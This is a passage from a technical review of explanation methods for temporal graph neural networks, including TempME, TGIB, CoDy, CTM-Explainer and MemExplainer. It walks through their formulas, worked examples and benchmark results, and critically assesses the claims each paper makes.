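Simultaneous events are also a problem. If someone sends the same recipient several emails with the same timestamp, at most one of them can be in a motif. In the Enron email dataset, each distinct interaction comes with 3.28 identical ones on average, and Chen and Ying list such dense data as a limitation.

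### From a motif to an importance score

TempME next turns each motif into a vector. It can't rely on node identities because it has to work for nodes that were absent from training. Instead, it describes an event by counting, for each position in a motif, how many sampled motifs have an event between the same two nodes at that position. If the pair u–w comes first in four motifs, second in one and third in two, the vector for a u–w event is (4, 1, 2). Both u–w events in the example get this vector because the count ignores when they happened.

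The time encoding, which has the same form as TGAT's Φ, distinguishes the two. TempME joins the event's own features, the encoding of its age and the count vector into one row per event. A small graph network then passes messages along the events of the motif, and the average of the resulting node vectors represents the whole motif. On Wikipedia with TGAT, leaving out the count vectors lowered TempME's accuracy score from 85.8 to 81.5, and leaving out the time encoding lowered it to 79.4.

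A final layer maps the motif's vector to an importance score p_I between 0 and 1. TempME then randomly keeps or drops each motif I, keeping it with probability p_I, and the explanation consists of all events in the kept motifs. If the user limits the explanation's size, TempME can instead keep only the highest-scoring motifs.

Training the network requires gradients, and a random choice between 0 and 1 doesn't have any. During training, TempME therefore replaces the choice with a smooth approximation, known as the Concrete relaxation:

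α_I = σ( [log(p_I / (1 − p_I)) + log(r / (1 − r))] / λ )

where r is a random number between 0 and 1, σ is the sigmoid function and λ is a temperature. The bracket is positive exactly when r > 1 − p_I, which happens with probability p_I. With p_I = 0.8 and r = 0.4, the bracket is 0.98. At λ = 1 this gives α_I = 0.73, a motif that is partly present, and at λ = 0.1 it gives 0.9999. The random part of the formula doesn't depend on the network, so the gradient can flow through p_I.

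### The information bottleneck and the shuffled graph

If the network had only to preserve the prediction, it could keep every motif. The information bottleneck is a principle for avoiding this. It looks for a compressed version of the input that still contains what matters for the output:

minimise −I(S; Y) + β · I(S; C)

Here I is mutual information, S is the explanation, Y is the model's original answer, C is the set of candidate events, and β sets how heavily information is penalised. The first term reduces to the −log p objective described earlier, which favours sets that give the model's original answer a high probability. The second term can't be computed directly, so TempME minimises an upper bound on it, which measures how far the importance scores are from a prior chosen in advance.

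The simplest prior gives every motif the same probability π of being in the explanation. The penalty is then the sum, over all motifs, of

p_I log(p_I / π) + (1 − p_I) log((1 − p_I) / (1 − π)).

The penalty is zero when every score equals π. With π = 0.3, raising one motif's score to 1 adds 1.20 to the penalty and lowering it to 0 adds 0.36, so a score moves away from 0.3 only if this improves the prediction enough to outweigh the added penalty.

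Chen and Ying object that this prior ignores how common each type of motif would be by chance. They therefore compare the real graph with a shuffled one that has the same events but with the timestamps reassigned at random. Shuffling preserves who interacts with whom and how often, and destroys the order. On Wikipedia, three interactions in a row between the same two nodes (010101) occur at a very different rate in the real graph, whereas chains (0112) are mostly what chance would produce. After some rearranging, the penalty with this prior is

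s log(s / π) + (1 − s) log((1 − s) / (1 − π)) + s · Σᵢ qᵢ log(qᵢ / mᵢ)

where s is the average importance score, qᵢ is the share of the total score that goes to motifs of type i, and mᵢ is the share of type i in the shuffled graph.

Because of the last part of the formula, a high score can reflect how rare a type of motif is compared with the shuffled graph, as well as what the motif does for the prediction. Suppose 80% of the sampled motifs are repeats and 20% are chains, while the shuffled graph has half of each, and π is 0.3. The penalty is then zero when repeats score 0.19 and chains score 0.75, and no longer when every motif scores 0.3. This preference for chains exists before the model's prediction has any influence. Chen and Ying acknowledge that the choice of reference graph may bias the explanations. The benefit they measured on Wikipedia was small for TGAT (85.6 to 85.8) and larger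 for GraphMixer (87.5 to 90.2).

### The experiments

Chen and Ying tested TempME on six datasets. Wikipedia and Reddit have detailed event features. Enron has none, and neither does UCI, a set of messages between students. US Legis records which US senators sponsored bills together, and Can.Parl. records which Canadian members of parliament voted alike. The accuracy score, ACC-AUC, is the percentage of explanations from which the model makes the same yes-or-no prediction as it does from the full history, averaged over explanation sizes from 0 to 30% of the candidates. Each cell below has T-GNNExplainer's score first and TempME's second.

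| Dataset | TGAT | TGN | GraphMixer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 85.74 → 85.81 | 93.51 → 95.80 | 87.69 → 90.15 |
| Reddit | 95.73 → 96.69 | 96.21 → 98.66 | 95.82 → 95.05 |
| UCI | 68.26 → 76.47 | 94.24 → 96.34 | 80.47 → 87.06 |
| Enron | 82.02 → 81.85 | 90.32 → 92.64 | 81.87 → 79.69 |
| US Legis | 90.37 → 96.10 | 90.40 → 94.37 | 93.04 → 95.00 |
| Can.Parl. | 80.67 → 84.48 | 84.70 → 90.63 | 93.78 → 95.98 |

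The "up to 8.21%" in the paper's abstract is a gain of 8.21 percentage points for TGAT on UCI, from 68.26 to 76.47. This was the largest gain in the 18 cases, and the median was about 2.3 points. TempME had the best score of all the methods tested in 15 cases. Two of the three exceptions were on Enron, where simultaneous emails may have lowered its score.

With TGN, randomly chosen events scored 91.9 on Wikipedia and 91.4 on Reddit, so a score of 95.8 is a much weaker sign that an explainer works than it would be if random choice scored low. TGN's memory may partly explain the high random scores, since an explainer that leaves the memory untouched also leaves much of the evidence in place.

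Once trained, TempME was much faster than T-GNNExplainer. For TGAT, it took 0.13 seconds per explanation on Wikipedia and 0.15 on Reddit, compared with 26.9 and 83.7 seconds for T-GNNExplainer. These times exclude training. *GRExplainer* includes motif extraction and training in its comparison, and on at least one dataset TempME takes more than three times as long as T-GNNExplainer, so it saves time only when it is used to explain many predictions.

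To measure whether explanations hang together, Chen and Ying defined cohesiveness as the average, over all pairs of chosen events, of

cos(|tᵢ − tⱼ| / ΔT) if the two events are adjacent in the graph, and 0 otherwise,

where ΔT is the time span of the candidate events. TempME scored 0.057 on Reddit and 0.075 on UCI, and T-GNNExplainer scored 0.040 and 0.054. But the measure is a poor test of connectedness. The cosine never falls below 0.54, so time has only a modest influence, and the score mostly reflects the fraction of pairs that are adjacent. A chain of 20 events is fully connected but can't score above 0.1, because only neighbouring links touch. Two separate clusters of ten events, each around its own hub and close in time, would score about 0.47.

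The abstract's other headline number, "up to 22.96%", measures a gain in prediction performance, not explanation quality. Chen and Ying averaged the motif vectors around each node and gave the result to the TGNN as an additional input. On US Legis, this raised TGAT's average precision from 72.35 to 95.31, a gain of 22.96 points. On Wikipedia no model gained more than 1.6 points, and on Enron TGN lost 0.8. The US Legis result is good evidence that motifs help predict events in that dataset. It also suggests that the original TGAT was missing much of this information, which is a reason for caution about explaining that model in terms of motifs.

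### Growing a subgraph node by node

GRExplainer, from December 2025, uses recurrent networks to build a connected explanation step by step rather than assembling it from ready-made patterns. For a stream of events, it takes the events around the target and lists their nodes in order of time. One network moves along the list and summarises the graph built so far. For each new node, a second network outputs the probability of a link to each of at most M earlier nodes, taking into account the links already chosen. GRExplainer then keeps the chosen links that exist in the original graph. With N nodes, the computation grows as M · N rather than with the number of events.

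This design favours connected subgraphs but doesn't guarantee them, because the second network can give a new node no links. It also makes one decision per pair of nodes in the list. Forty edits by one user to one page would therefore share a single decision, the same weakness static explainers have, unless a node appears in the list once for every event.

The loss function in *GRExplainer* is also puzzling. It is the size of the subgraph minus a multiple of |ŷ − y|, where ŷ is the prediction on the explanation and y is the original prediction. Minimising this would push the two predictions apart, although the stated aim is to align them. The sign would make sense if ŷ were the prediction after removing the explanation, and the paper's main metric does measure how much the prediction changes when the explanation is masked.

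On this metric, GRExplainer's best score for TGN on the MOOC dataset was 1.777, compared with 0.005 for the strongest baseline. The paper reports this as a 35,440% improvement, which is so large because the baseline is close to zero. For TGAT on Wikipedia, GRExplainer scored 0.567 and TempME scored 0.001, which is hard to reconcile with TempME's earlier results. GRExplainer also had the best cohesiveness for TGAT on MOOC, but only narrowly, with −4.644 against T-GNNExplainer's −4.655. TempME came last at −5.081. Chen and Ying's formula can't produce negative values, so these scores must be on another scale.

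### Predicting and explaining in one model

TempME and GRExplainer both explain an existing TGNN, while TGIB builds the explainer into the model itself. *Self-Explainable Temporal Graph Networks based on Graph Information Bottleneck* introduced TGIB in 2024 and presented it as the first temporal graph model with a built-in explainer.

TGIB uses attention much like TGAT's to compute a vector for the target event and one for each candidate event. A small network compares the target with each candidate and outputs the probability of keeping that candidate. TGIB samples which candidates to keep, combines their vectors into one and uses it to make the prediction. Its training loss is the prediction error plus an information penalty that uses the same prior for every event. The error is measured against what really happened, because there is no earlier model's prediction to match. TGIB scores events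 one by one, and nothing in its objective encourages the chosen events to be connected.

When the test included nodes seen in training, TGIB had the highest average precision on five of six datasets. It scored 91.6 on US Legis, against 75.1 for the next-best model, and came second on Enron, with 82.4 against 89.6. These numbers are harder to interpret because the target's vector includes the features of the target event itself, which a forecaster wouldn't have before the event occurs. To make a false example, TGIB swaps in a random node but keeps the true event's features, so the model could learn to spot false examples by the mismatch. Consistent with this, TGIB's lead was smallest on UCI and absent on Enron, the datasets without event features. However, other models have since scored above 94 on US Legis, so high precision there may not need such a shortcut.

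ST-TGExplainer, the built-in method from May 2026, builds on the observation that TGNNs predict repeated interactions better than first-time ones. *ST-TGExplainer* calls these stability and transition patterns and argues that explanations should include both. The model considers only recent events that involve u or v, so every event it can choose is directly attached to the target. It gives each event a probability of being kept, as TGIB does. It then counts how often each pair of nodes occurs in the sampled history, and a small network converts the count into a weight between 0 and 1. This weight divides each kept event between a "repeated" part and a "new" part. The model encodes the parts separately and predicts from both. During training, a second network learns to distinguish matching pairs of parts from mismatched pairs with the same label. The model learns to make this difficult, which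 discourages the two parts from containing the same information.

The split only approximates what the names suggest. If u contacted w twice, both events get the same weight, even though the first was a first contact. A node that u contacted before the recent history counts as new if it appears only once in that history.

Still, the split seems to help. Without it, the model's ACC-AUC fell from 92.5 to 88.6 on Wikipedia and from 96.0 to 88.1 on UCI. On Wikipedia, where 88% of interactions are repeats, using only the repeated part worked much better than using only the new part (87.9 against 77.6). On UCI, where 66% are repeats, the two were about equal (84.7 and 85.2). The full model had the best ACC-AUC on five of the six datasets.

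### What a built-in explanation gains and loses

A model that produces an explanation along with its prediction needs no separate explainer that must be retrained when the graph grows, and the explanation takes almost no additional computation. The penalty on information may also improve predictions by discouraging the model from using irrelevant events.

TGIB's predictions can depend on events it didn't select, because its predictor receives the vector of the target event as well as the combined vector of the selected events. The target event's vector contains information taken from the neighbourhoods of u and v before any selection. Built-in explanations are often said to be faithful by construction because the model has to predict from the events it selects, but this reasoning doesn't apply to TGIB. *Self-Explainable Temporal Graph Networks* includes a proof that the training objective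 finds the true explanation, but the proof assumes that the explanatory events can be recovered from the label, up to independent noise. This can hardly be true of real histories, since a yes-or-no label contains at most one bit.

ST-TGExplainer is stricter, because its predictor works from the two parts of the selected set. But the component that selects events sees the whole recent history and trains together with the predictor, so in principle the two could develop a code. The selector might compute the answer from all the events, then keep the newest event for "yes" and the oldest for "no". The predictor would learn to read this signal, and the selected event would preserve the answer every time, but a reader would learn nothing from it about the evidence. I know of no sign that either model does this, but a high ACC-AUC wouldn't reveal it. An explainer like TempME is less exposed to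 the problem, because the TGNN it explains was trained on full histories and doesn't adapt to the explainer.

Comparisons between the two approaches are also of limited use because the published scores come from explaining different models. In the results table of *ST-TGExplainer*, the scores for the after-the-fact methods are identical, including the margins of error, to those that Chen and Ying published for GraphMixer in 2023. Those methods explain GraphMixer's predictions, whereas TGIB and ST-TGExplainer explain their own. On UCI, ST-TGExplainer scores 96.0 and TempME scores 87.1. ST-TGExplainer may explain better, or its predictions may be easier to preserve with a few events. On the same dataset, TempME scored 76.5 for TGAT and 96.3 for TGN, so changing the model alone can change the score by about 20 points.

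For an investigation after the fact, the biggest drawback of a built-in explainer such as TGIB is that it can't explain a decision another model has already made. If a bank's TGNN blocked a payment last month, training TGIB on the same data would only explain what TGIB would have done. Only an after-the-fact method can be applied to the model that made the decision. To use a built-in explainer, the bank would have had to deploy it beforehand and accept any difference in accuracy.

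### Whether connectedness costs faithfulness

Making a TGAT explanation more connected doesn't always make it less faithful. When TGAT has only the events in S, an event has no effect on the logit unless TGAT can reach it from u or v by stepping back in time through other events in S. In the sampling example, keeping only w–z at 8 gives the same logit as keeping nothing, because TGAT can reach w–z only through u–w at 9. We can therefore take a scattered set from T-GNNExplainer, delete every event without a path to the target, and get a smaller set with exactly the same logit. This might not hold for an implementation that hides events without deleting them.

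Requiring explanations to be connected has a drawback when a method requires more than a path to the target. TempME keeps or drops whole motifs, so an unimportant event can enter the explanation because it shares a motif with an important one. In the earlier four-event example, event a alone exactly reproduces the full history's logit of 2.0. If the only motifs are {a, c} and {b, d}, TempME can select the first (logit 2.4), the second (1.6) or both (2.0), but it can't select {a} alone, and ACC-AUC doesn't reflect this limitation.

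There is little experimental evidence on the trade-off between accuracy and cohesion. TempME was usually both more accurate and more cohesive than T-GNNExplainer, which suggests that the accuracy lost by using motifs is often small compared with the gain from a better-trained selector. In an experiment in *GRExplainer*, however, replacing the time-ordered list of nodes with a random one sometimes made the explanations slightly more accurate but often made them incoherent.

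The benefit to the reader is less certain than these papers assume. TempME and GRExplainer both measure it with a formula, which can't show whether people understand the model better. A connected pattern can also mislead because it makes sense. Someone who sees the triangle u–w, w–z, u–z will probably conclude that the model has learned about friends of friends, even if only u's recent message to w affected the prediction. To check, one can run the model on each part of the triangle as well as on the whole. If u–w alone gives nearly the same logit, the triangle is a convenient way to present the event but shows little about how the model used it.

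## How CoDy finds the events whose removal changes a prediction

CoDy looks for past events whose removal changes a prediction, whereas T-GNNExplainer and TempME look for events that preserve it. Qu, Gomm and Färber introduced CoDy in a March 2024 preprint, *Greedy and CoDy*, together with GreeDy, a simpler search that serves as a baseline. The results below come from the peer-reviewed version, *CoDy*, which appeared at the ICML conference in July 2025.

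### The condition and the search space

Write G for everything that happened before the target event, and G∖X for the same history without the events in X. The set X is a counterfactual explanation if

p(f(G)) ≠ p(f(G∖X))

where f is the logit and p is the model's yes-or-no answer. Qu and colleagues want to find such a set for as many predictions as possible, and they want it to contain as few events as possible. These aims have to go together, because a search that may remove half the history will flip more predictions but explain less about each.

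CoDy searches only among events within k steps of the target in the graph, where k is the number of layers in the TGNN, and keeps the most recent of these, up to 64 in the main experiments. Sixty-four candidate events still form 2⁶⁴, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, possible sets. CoDy never removes any other events from the history, so if those are enough for the model to predict "yes", removing all 64 candidates won't change the prediction.

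### Four ways to rank the events

The search has time to test only a few hundred of the many possible sets of events, so it matters which events it tries first. CoDy and GreeDy can both rank events by any of four selection policies. The random policy shuffles the candidate events and serves as a control. The temporal policy puts the most recent events first. The spatio-temporal policy starts with the events closest to the target in the graph and breaks ties by recency.

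The remaining policy runs the model once without each candidate and ranks the candidates by how far their removal shifts the logit towards the opposite answer:

Δ(X) = f(G) − f(G∖X) if the original answer is "will occur", and f(G∖X) − f(G) if it is "will not occur".

The preprint calls this policy "local gradient", although it involves no gradient, and the ICML version renames it "event-impact". The policy has the same weakness as PBONE, and it also ranks c ahead of a and b in the four-event example.

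### How a greedy search gets stuck

GreeDy removes one event at a time and never puts one back. At each step, the policy selects up to ten further events, and GreeDy runs the model without each of them in turn. It keeps the removal that shifts the logit furthest towards the opposite prediction. It stops when the prediction flips or when none of the selected removals shifts the logit any further.

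*CoDy* illustrates a successful search in which three successive removals lower the logit from 2.854 to 1.996, then 0.816 and finally −0.052, which flips the prediction. Like PBONE, this approach is hard to improve on if events contribute independently to the logit, as long as the policy proposes the right events.

The four-event example has a logit of 2.0 on the full history, and its counterfactual explanation is {a, b}. These are the sets GreeDy could reach in two steps:

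| Events removed | Logit | Shift Δ |
|---|---|---|
| c | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| a | 2.0 | 0 |
| b | 2.0 | 0 |
| d | 2.4 | −0.4 |
| c, a | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| c, b | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| c, d | 2.0 | 0 |
| a, b | −1.0 | 3.0 |

GreeDy tries removing each of the four events alone and chooses c. Once c is removed, removing a or b too leaves the logit at 1.6, and removing d too raises it to 2.0. None of these helps, so GreeDy stops and returns {c}. To find {a, b}, it would have had to start by removing a or b, and neither removal changes the logit on its own.

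Removing c doesn't flip the prediction, so {c} isn't a counterfactual explanation, and returning it is worse than returning no answer if the reader takes it for one. The set {c} isn't a factual explanation either, because c alone gives a logit of −0.6.

GreeDy can also flip the prediction but return more events than necessary. Suppose a adds a further 0.1 of its own, so that a and b are not quite redundant. GreeDy again removes c first, but removing a now moves the prediction slightly closer to flipping, and removing b then flips it. GreeDy returns {a, b, c}, although {a, b} would have been enough.

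### How CoDy gets out again

CoDy uses Monte Carlo tree search, as T-GNNExplainer does, but starts from the opposite end. Each position in its tree is a set of removed events, beginning with none, and each move removes one more. T-GNNExplainer keeps deleting until only a few events remain and then scores them. CoDy runs the model at every position it visits, so it meets small sets of removed events before large ones. Each position gets the score

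score(X) = max(0, Δ(X) / |f(G)|)

A score above 1 means that the prediction has flipped. In the example, removing c scores 0.4/2.0 = 0.2, and removing a and b together scores 3.0/2.0 = 1.5. Once the search explores below a position, that position's score becomes the average of its own result and all the results below it.

In each iteration, CoDy moves down from the root by choosing the position with the highest selection score,

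α · score + (1 − α) · exploration

The exploration term comes from UCB1, a rule for choosing among options with uncertain rewards. The standard form of the term is √(2 ln N / n), where n is the number of visits to the position and N is the number of visits to its parent. The selection policy only breaks ties, and tie-breaking matters most when several positions are still untested.

Suppose α is 2/3, the value in the experiments, and CoDy has tested the intact history, the four single removals, and {a, c}. The root has six visits, the removal of c has two, and the removal of a has one. The selection score for c is 2/3 · 0.2 + 1/3 · √(ln 6) ≈ 0.58. The score for a is higher, 1/3 · √(2 ln 6) ≈ 0.63, even though removing a had no effect on the prediction. So the search returns to a, and once it also removes b, the prediction flips.

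*CoDy* describes α = 2/3 as emphasising exploration, but α multiplies the known score, so a higher value favours removals that have already scored well. *CoDy* also interprets α this way in its sensitivity analysis, where raising α improves the results.

CoDy doesn't extend a set that already flips the prediction, because adding events would only make it larger. After at most 300 iterations, it returns the smallest such set it has found. If several are equally small, it returns the one that shifts the prediction most.

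If CoDy finds no set of events whose removal flips the prediction, it returns the set that shifts the prediction most. Qu and colleagues present this fallback as a strength because every prediction gets an explanation, but a user needs to know whether removing the returned set flips the prediction or only shifts it. In the example, a search that ran out of time before trying {a, b} would return {c}, as GreeDy does.

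### How often the searches find a flip

*CoDy* tests the methods on Wikipedia and on two datasets from a student social network, UCI-Messages and UCI-Forums. It evaluates correct and wrong predictions separately. The table shows the percentage of predictions that flipped when the explanation was removed, with correct predictions before the slash and wrong ones after it.

| Model and method | UCI-Messages | UCI-Forums | Wikipedia |
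|---|---|---|---|
| TGN: T-GNNExplainer | 10 / 25 | 5 / 28 | 5 / 22 |
| TGN: GreeDy, spatio-temporal | 20 / 38 | 46 / 30 | 14 / 39 |
| TGN: CoDy, spatio-temporal | 20 / 41 | 44 / 36 | 18 / 53 |
| TGN: CoDy, event-impact | 17 / 42 | 40 / 41 | 16 / 54 |
| TGAT: T-GNNExplainer | 14 / 8 | 11 / 19 | 8 / 24 |
| TGAT: GreeDy, spatio-temporal | 38 / 34 | 47 / 35 | 14 / 39 |
| TGAT: CoDy, spatio-temporal | 32 / 33 | 56 / 35 | 18 / 35 |
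| TGAT: CoDy, event-impact | 24 / 32 | 48 / 34 | 18 / 41 |

With the spatio-temporal policy, which the paper recommends for practical use, CoDy flipped fewer than half of the predictions in ten of the twelve settings. For correct predictions on Wikipedia, 82% of its explanations were fallback sets. But the explanations were short. For TGN, they contained 4% to 8% of the candidates, or about three to five events when all 64 candidate places are filled.

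The gap between CoDy and T-GNNExplainer is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because T-GNNExplainer doesn't look for events whose removal flips the prediction. The comparison with GreeDy is more useful, and the two methods' results are close. The headline result in the ICML version is that CoDy improves on GreeDy's AUFSC by 16% when fidelity is measured by how often removing events flips the prediction. This figure is for TGN with the spatio-temporal policy. The largest gains are on Wikipedia, from 0.12 to 0.16 for correct predictions and from 0.37 to 0.50 for wrong ones. On UCI-Messages and UCI-Forums, the two methods are within 0.01 of each other for correct predictions. For TGAT with the same policy, GreeDy flipped more predictions than CoDy in three of the six settings, and CoDy flipped more in two. On UCI-Messages, GreeDy flipped more partly because it removed more events.

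The preprint's abstract reports an "up to 59% higher success rate" in finding counterfactuals. That figure is a best case on a different measure, so the 16% average doesn't directly replace it, but the average is a better guide to what a user can expect.

GreeDy depends much more on its policy than CoDy does. The spatio-temporal policy improved GreeDy's AUFSC by 485% on average over random ranking, and CoDy's by 37%. GreeDy's gain is so large partly because it hardly ever succeeds with random ranking. It evaluates at most ten candidates per step and can't recover from a bad choice, whereas CoDy has enough iterations to make up for a poor ranking.

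#### Correct and wrong predictions

For TGN on UCI-Messages and Wikipedia, CoDy flipped wrong predictions at least twice as often as correct ones. Qu and colleagues suggest that a wrong prediction tends to rest on a few misleading events, while most of the history supports a correct one. Alternatively, the model may be less confident when it is wrong, so the logit starts closer to zero and a smaller shift would flip the prediction. The published averages don't distinguish between these explanations. The pattern didn't appear with TGAT on UCI-Messages, where CoDy flipped 32% of correct predictions and 33% of wrong ones.

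The ICML version reports that CoDy's explanations are also good factual explanations, meaning that the model usually gives its original answer when it sees only the explanation. With TGN, it did so for at least 86% of wrong predictions. But GreeDy with random ranking scored higher, at 97% on UCI-Messages, although its explanations contained only about 2% of the candidates and removing them flipped only 8% of predictions. If almost any small set preserves the answer, a high score doesn't show that the events in the set matter. Small sets probably preserve the answer because the model tends to answer "no" when it has almost no history, and many of the wrong predictions were "no" to begin with.

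The test is harder to pass by accident when the prediction is correct, and CoDy does well on these cases. On Wikipedia with TGN, its explanations preserved the answer in 91% of cases. T-GNNExplainer, which was designed for this purpose and returned a larger share of its candidates, did so in 90%. Qu and colleagues think an approximation in T-GNNExplainer's code may worsen its results, because the code processes events in batches and can produce a different output from the real model's.

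The two methods nevertheless choose very different events. *CoDy* measures overlap by the Jaccard similarity, the number of shared events divided by the number that appear in either explanation. For correct Wikipedia predictions, the similarity between T-GNNExplainer and CoDy was at most 0.11. The difference in the explanations' sizes accounts for some of the low similarity, but if CoDy's four or five events had all been among T-GNNExplainer's ten or so, the similarity would have been above 0.4.

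#### What a failed search means

CoDy sometimes fails because it limits the number of search iterations and candidate events. With 300 iterations, a search that tests all 64 single events can test at most 236 of the 2,016 pairs. Qu and colleagues raised the limit to 1,200 iterations in a setting where GreeDy had been ahead, and every version of CoDy overtook it, though the spatio-temporal version needed close to 1,000 iterations. In another test with TGAT on UCI-Messages, extending the candidate list from 64 to 96 events also produced more flips. So when CoDy finds no counterfactual, one may still exist among the candidates or outside them.

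CoDy spends about 98% of its time running the TGNN, so more searching adds substantially to its runtime. With the spatio-temporal policy, it made between 236 and 288 model calls per explanation for TGN, compared with 22 to 58 for GreeDy. After CoDy finds a set of events whose removal changes the prediction, it keeps looking for a smaller one, so stopping at the first set would save time. Qu and colleagues suggest running GreeDy first and using CoDy only if GreeDy fails.

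### Three methods from 2026

#### Drawing whole sets at random

QIEA-TGX, the method of Mitani and Sasaki, draws whole sets of events at random, so it doesn't need each single removal to improve the result. "Quantum-inspired" refers to the notation, and the method runs on an ordinary computer. Each candidate event has a pair of numbers (α, β) with α² + β² = 1, where β² is the probability that the event is in the next set. All probabilities start at 50%. The method draws a set, runs the TGNN and compares the result with the best so far. If the new set is no better, the method takes every event that is in only one of the two sets and rotates its pair by a small angle towards the best set. With the default angle of 1.8 degrees, one rotation can raise a probability from 50% to about 53%. The method also keeps every probability between 10% and 90% so that the search doesn't settle too early.

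The method first draws events that involve one of the target's two nodes. It considers more distant events only if the events already drawn connect them to the target. On Reddit, this raised counterfactual fidelity by about 25%.

The same search handles factual and counterfactual explanations, but with different objectives. For counterfactuals, it looks for the events whose removal most lowers the model's probability for its original answer, within a fixed size limit. Unlike CoDy, the method does not aim for the smallest set of events or require that removing them flip the prediction. The default limit is 20% of the candidates, or up to 44 events.

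Mitani and Sasaki compared QIEA-TGX with GreeDy but not with CoDy. For TGAT, the average fall in probability was almost the same for both methods, 0.560 against GreeDy's 0.568 on Wikipedia and 0.825 against 0.823 on Reddit. For TGN, QIEA-TGX was clearly better, with 0.443 against 0.352 on Wikipedia and 0.597 against 0.509 on Reddit. The "up to 31%" improvement in the abstract matches a factual comparison, where the scores were 0.084 and 0.064. The saving in time, up to 92%, may matter more in practice. Mitani and Sasaki also show an example in which GreeDy may have stopped at a local optimum, a set that no single change improves. This is weak evidence, because GreeDy's nine events scored 0.854 and QIEA-TGX's ten scored 0.855.

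#### Learning which events to remove

*Generating Counterfactual Temporal Motifs* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduced CTM-Explainer, which uses reinforcement learning to train a network to choose the events one after another, learning from a reward after each choice. CTM stands for "counterfactual temporal motif", but unlike in TempME, a motif here is the set of changed events and needn't match a recurring pattern. The definition allows adding artificial events as well as removing real ones, though all the comparisons use only removal.

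The paper calls CTM-Explainer, to its authors' knowledge, the first post-hoc counterfactual framework for TGNNs. This is incorrect, because the CoDy preprint appeared fourteen months before the journal received the manuscript in May 2025. The published article doesn't cite CoDy or compare CTM-Explainer with it.

Its reward also fails to distinguish removals that weaken the original answer from those that strengthen it. The paper starts with the fall in the probability of that answer, then replaces it with a divergence, which measures how much the model's output differs before and after the removal and is never negative. In the four-event example, removing c gives a reward of 0.009 and removing d gives 0.008, although removing d makes the model more confident in its original answer. Removing a or b gives no reward. If the network takes the highest reward at each step, as the paper describes,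 it removes c and then d, because a and b still give no reward once c is gone. Removing both returns the logit to 2.0, where it began.

Once trained, CTM-Explainer explained 800 TGN predictions on Wikipedia in 112 seconds, while T-GNNExplainer took 17,002. It also lowered the model's output further than the other explainers in eight of ten comparisons. However, this score takes the best result over all explanation sizes from 5% to 95% of the candidate events, and at 95% the explainer includes almost all of them. In the paper's control experiment, an untrained network with random parameters came within 1% of the trained one on Wikipedia and Reddit, which suggests that the choice of events has little effect on the score.

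#### A guarantee, and what it covers

*Training-free Counterfactual Explanation for Temporal Graph Model Inference* presents TemGX, a method that needs no training. TemGX scores candidates' influence by combining graph structure with time decay, and selects those that score highest within a size limit. Its algorithms come with guarantees, which CoDy and GreeDy lack. An unofficial summary of the paper on the website Paper Notes says that the selected set reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible influence score, and that a separate step checks whether removal changes the prediction.

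A guarantee of this kind requires diminishing returns, meaning that an item adds no more to a larger set than to a smaller one. The shift in the logit doesn't have this property. In the four-event example, removing b alone shifts the logit by 0, but removing b after removing a shifts it by 3.0. So the 63% guarantee applies to the influence score, and TemGX may not find a flip, or may find one that isn't the smallest.

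The summary reports that, with TGN, TemGX had higher fidelity than CoDy and was faster. On UCI-Messages, TemGX had a fidelity of 0.468, against 0.394 for CoDy, and took 8.2 seconds per explanation instead of 35. On Wikipedia, its fidelity was 0.262, against 0.219 for CoDy, and it took 12.5 seconds instead of 125. A score that predicts influence well could save many model runs, even if its guarantee doesn't cover prediction flips.

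### What a flip shows about causes

Qu and colleagues credit counterfactual explanations with an "ability to establish causal relationships", and CTM-Explainer calls its reward a causal effect. This causal language is correct for the model in a narrow sense. If removing a set of events changes the model's prediction while everything else stays the same, the removal caused the change.

A counterfactual explanation shows which events the model's answer depends on given a particular recorded history, so a gap in the record can change which events the explanation contains. Suppose that event b in the four-event example happened but nobody recorded it. The logit is still 2.0, but removing a now flips the answer by itself, whereas removing a has no effect when b is in the record. Event a can therefore look decisive or irrelevant depending on whether b was recorded, even though the model is the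 same.

Removing an event shows what the model would predict without it, which can differ from what would have happened in the real world. In an example from *CoDy*, a model predicts that a student will post on a forum called Math 2, and removing the student's earlier post on Math 1 changes the prediction. The paper concludes that without the first post, the second would not have occurred, but the test shows only that the model would not have predicted it. Yu and Ha (2026) point out in *From Explanations to Interventions* that a causal claim about the real world also needs a causal model and assumptions that justify drawing the conclusion from the data.

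Yu and Ha also distinguish between changing a prediction and reaching a chosen alternative. For a yes-or-no answer the two are the same, but when a model picks one of a thousand items, changing its prediction could produce any of the others. Their method takes the desired alternative as an input and works out which past events to change, but it needs a model whose reasoning steps can be inspected, which rules out TGAT and TGN. They tried six of the resulting changes, all to medical treatments, in a separate simulator. Five led to the patient's survival, as intended, but the sixth did not, although it had produced the desired prediction.

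## Tracing a prediction back through the model's memory

In a model with node memory, such as TGN, a recent event affects the prediction in two ways. The model reads the event directly as one of the sampled neighbours, and it has already used the event to update the memories of the two nodes involved. An explainer that hides the event from the neighbourhood removes the direct effect but not the effect through memory.

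Suppose the logit is −1 without any history, and a single past event adds 1 directly and 2 through its trace in memory, giving a full logit of 2. If an explainer hides the event but leaves the memory unchanged, the logit falls to 1 and the answer stays "yes", so the event looks unnecessary. Running the model on a history without the event gives −1 and changes the answer to "no". Keeping the memory fixed also causes problems for factual explanations, because an empty set of events still gives a logit of 1 and so counts as sufficient, although it explains nothing.

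*Towards the Explainability of Temporal Graph Networks* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces MemExplainer to cover both routes. To explain a prediction, MemExplainer runs the model on the full history, without deleting events, then works backwards through the computation and divides the logit among the old and recent events that fed into it.

### The two trees

The topology attribution tree covers the last stage of the model, in which TGN computes an embedding for each of the target's two nodes. The root is the embedding of one node, say u. Its branches are the inputs to that embedding: u's own memory, the memories of its recent neighbours, and the features and ages of the events that link them. If the model has two layers, each neighbour branches once more. The tree attributes part of the logit directly to recent events and the rest to memory vectors.

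The memory backtracking tree divides up the share of the logit attributed to a memory vector. Its root is the node's memory at the time of the prediction. At the latest event that updated this memory, the root branches into the node's own memory just before the event, the other node's memory just before it, and the event itself. Each of the two older memories then branches in the same way at its own latest update. An old event that the model no longer samples can therefore still receive a share of the logit.

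The number of memories to trace can double with every level, so MemExplainer stops at a fixed depth, which was 5 in the main experiments.

### Dividing a score by relevance propagation

To decide how much each branch receives, MemExplainer uses layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method from 2015. LRP starts with the logit as the "relevance" of the output and passes it back one layer at a time. If a neuron with relevance R computed its value from inputs h₁, h₂, … with weights w₁, w₂, …, input i receives

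Rᵢ = R · hᵢwᵢ / Σⱼ hⱼwⱼ

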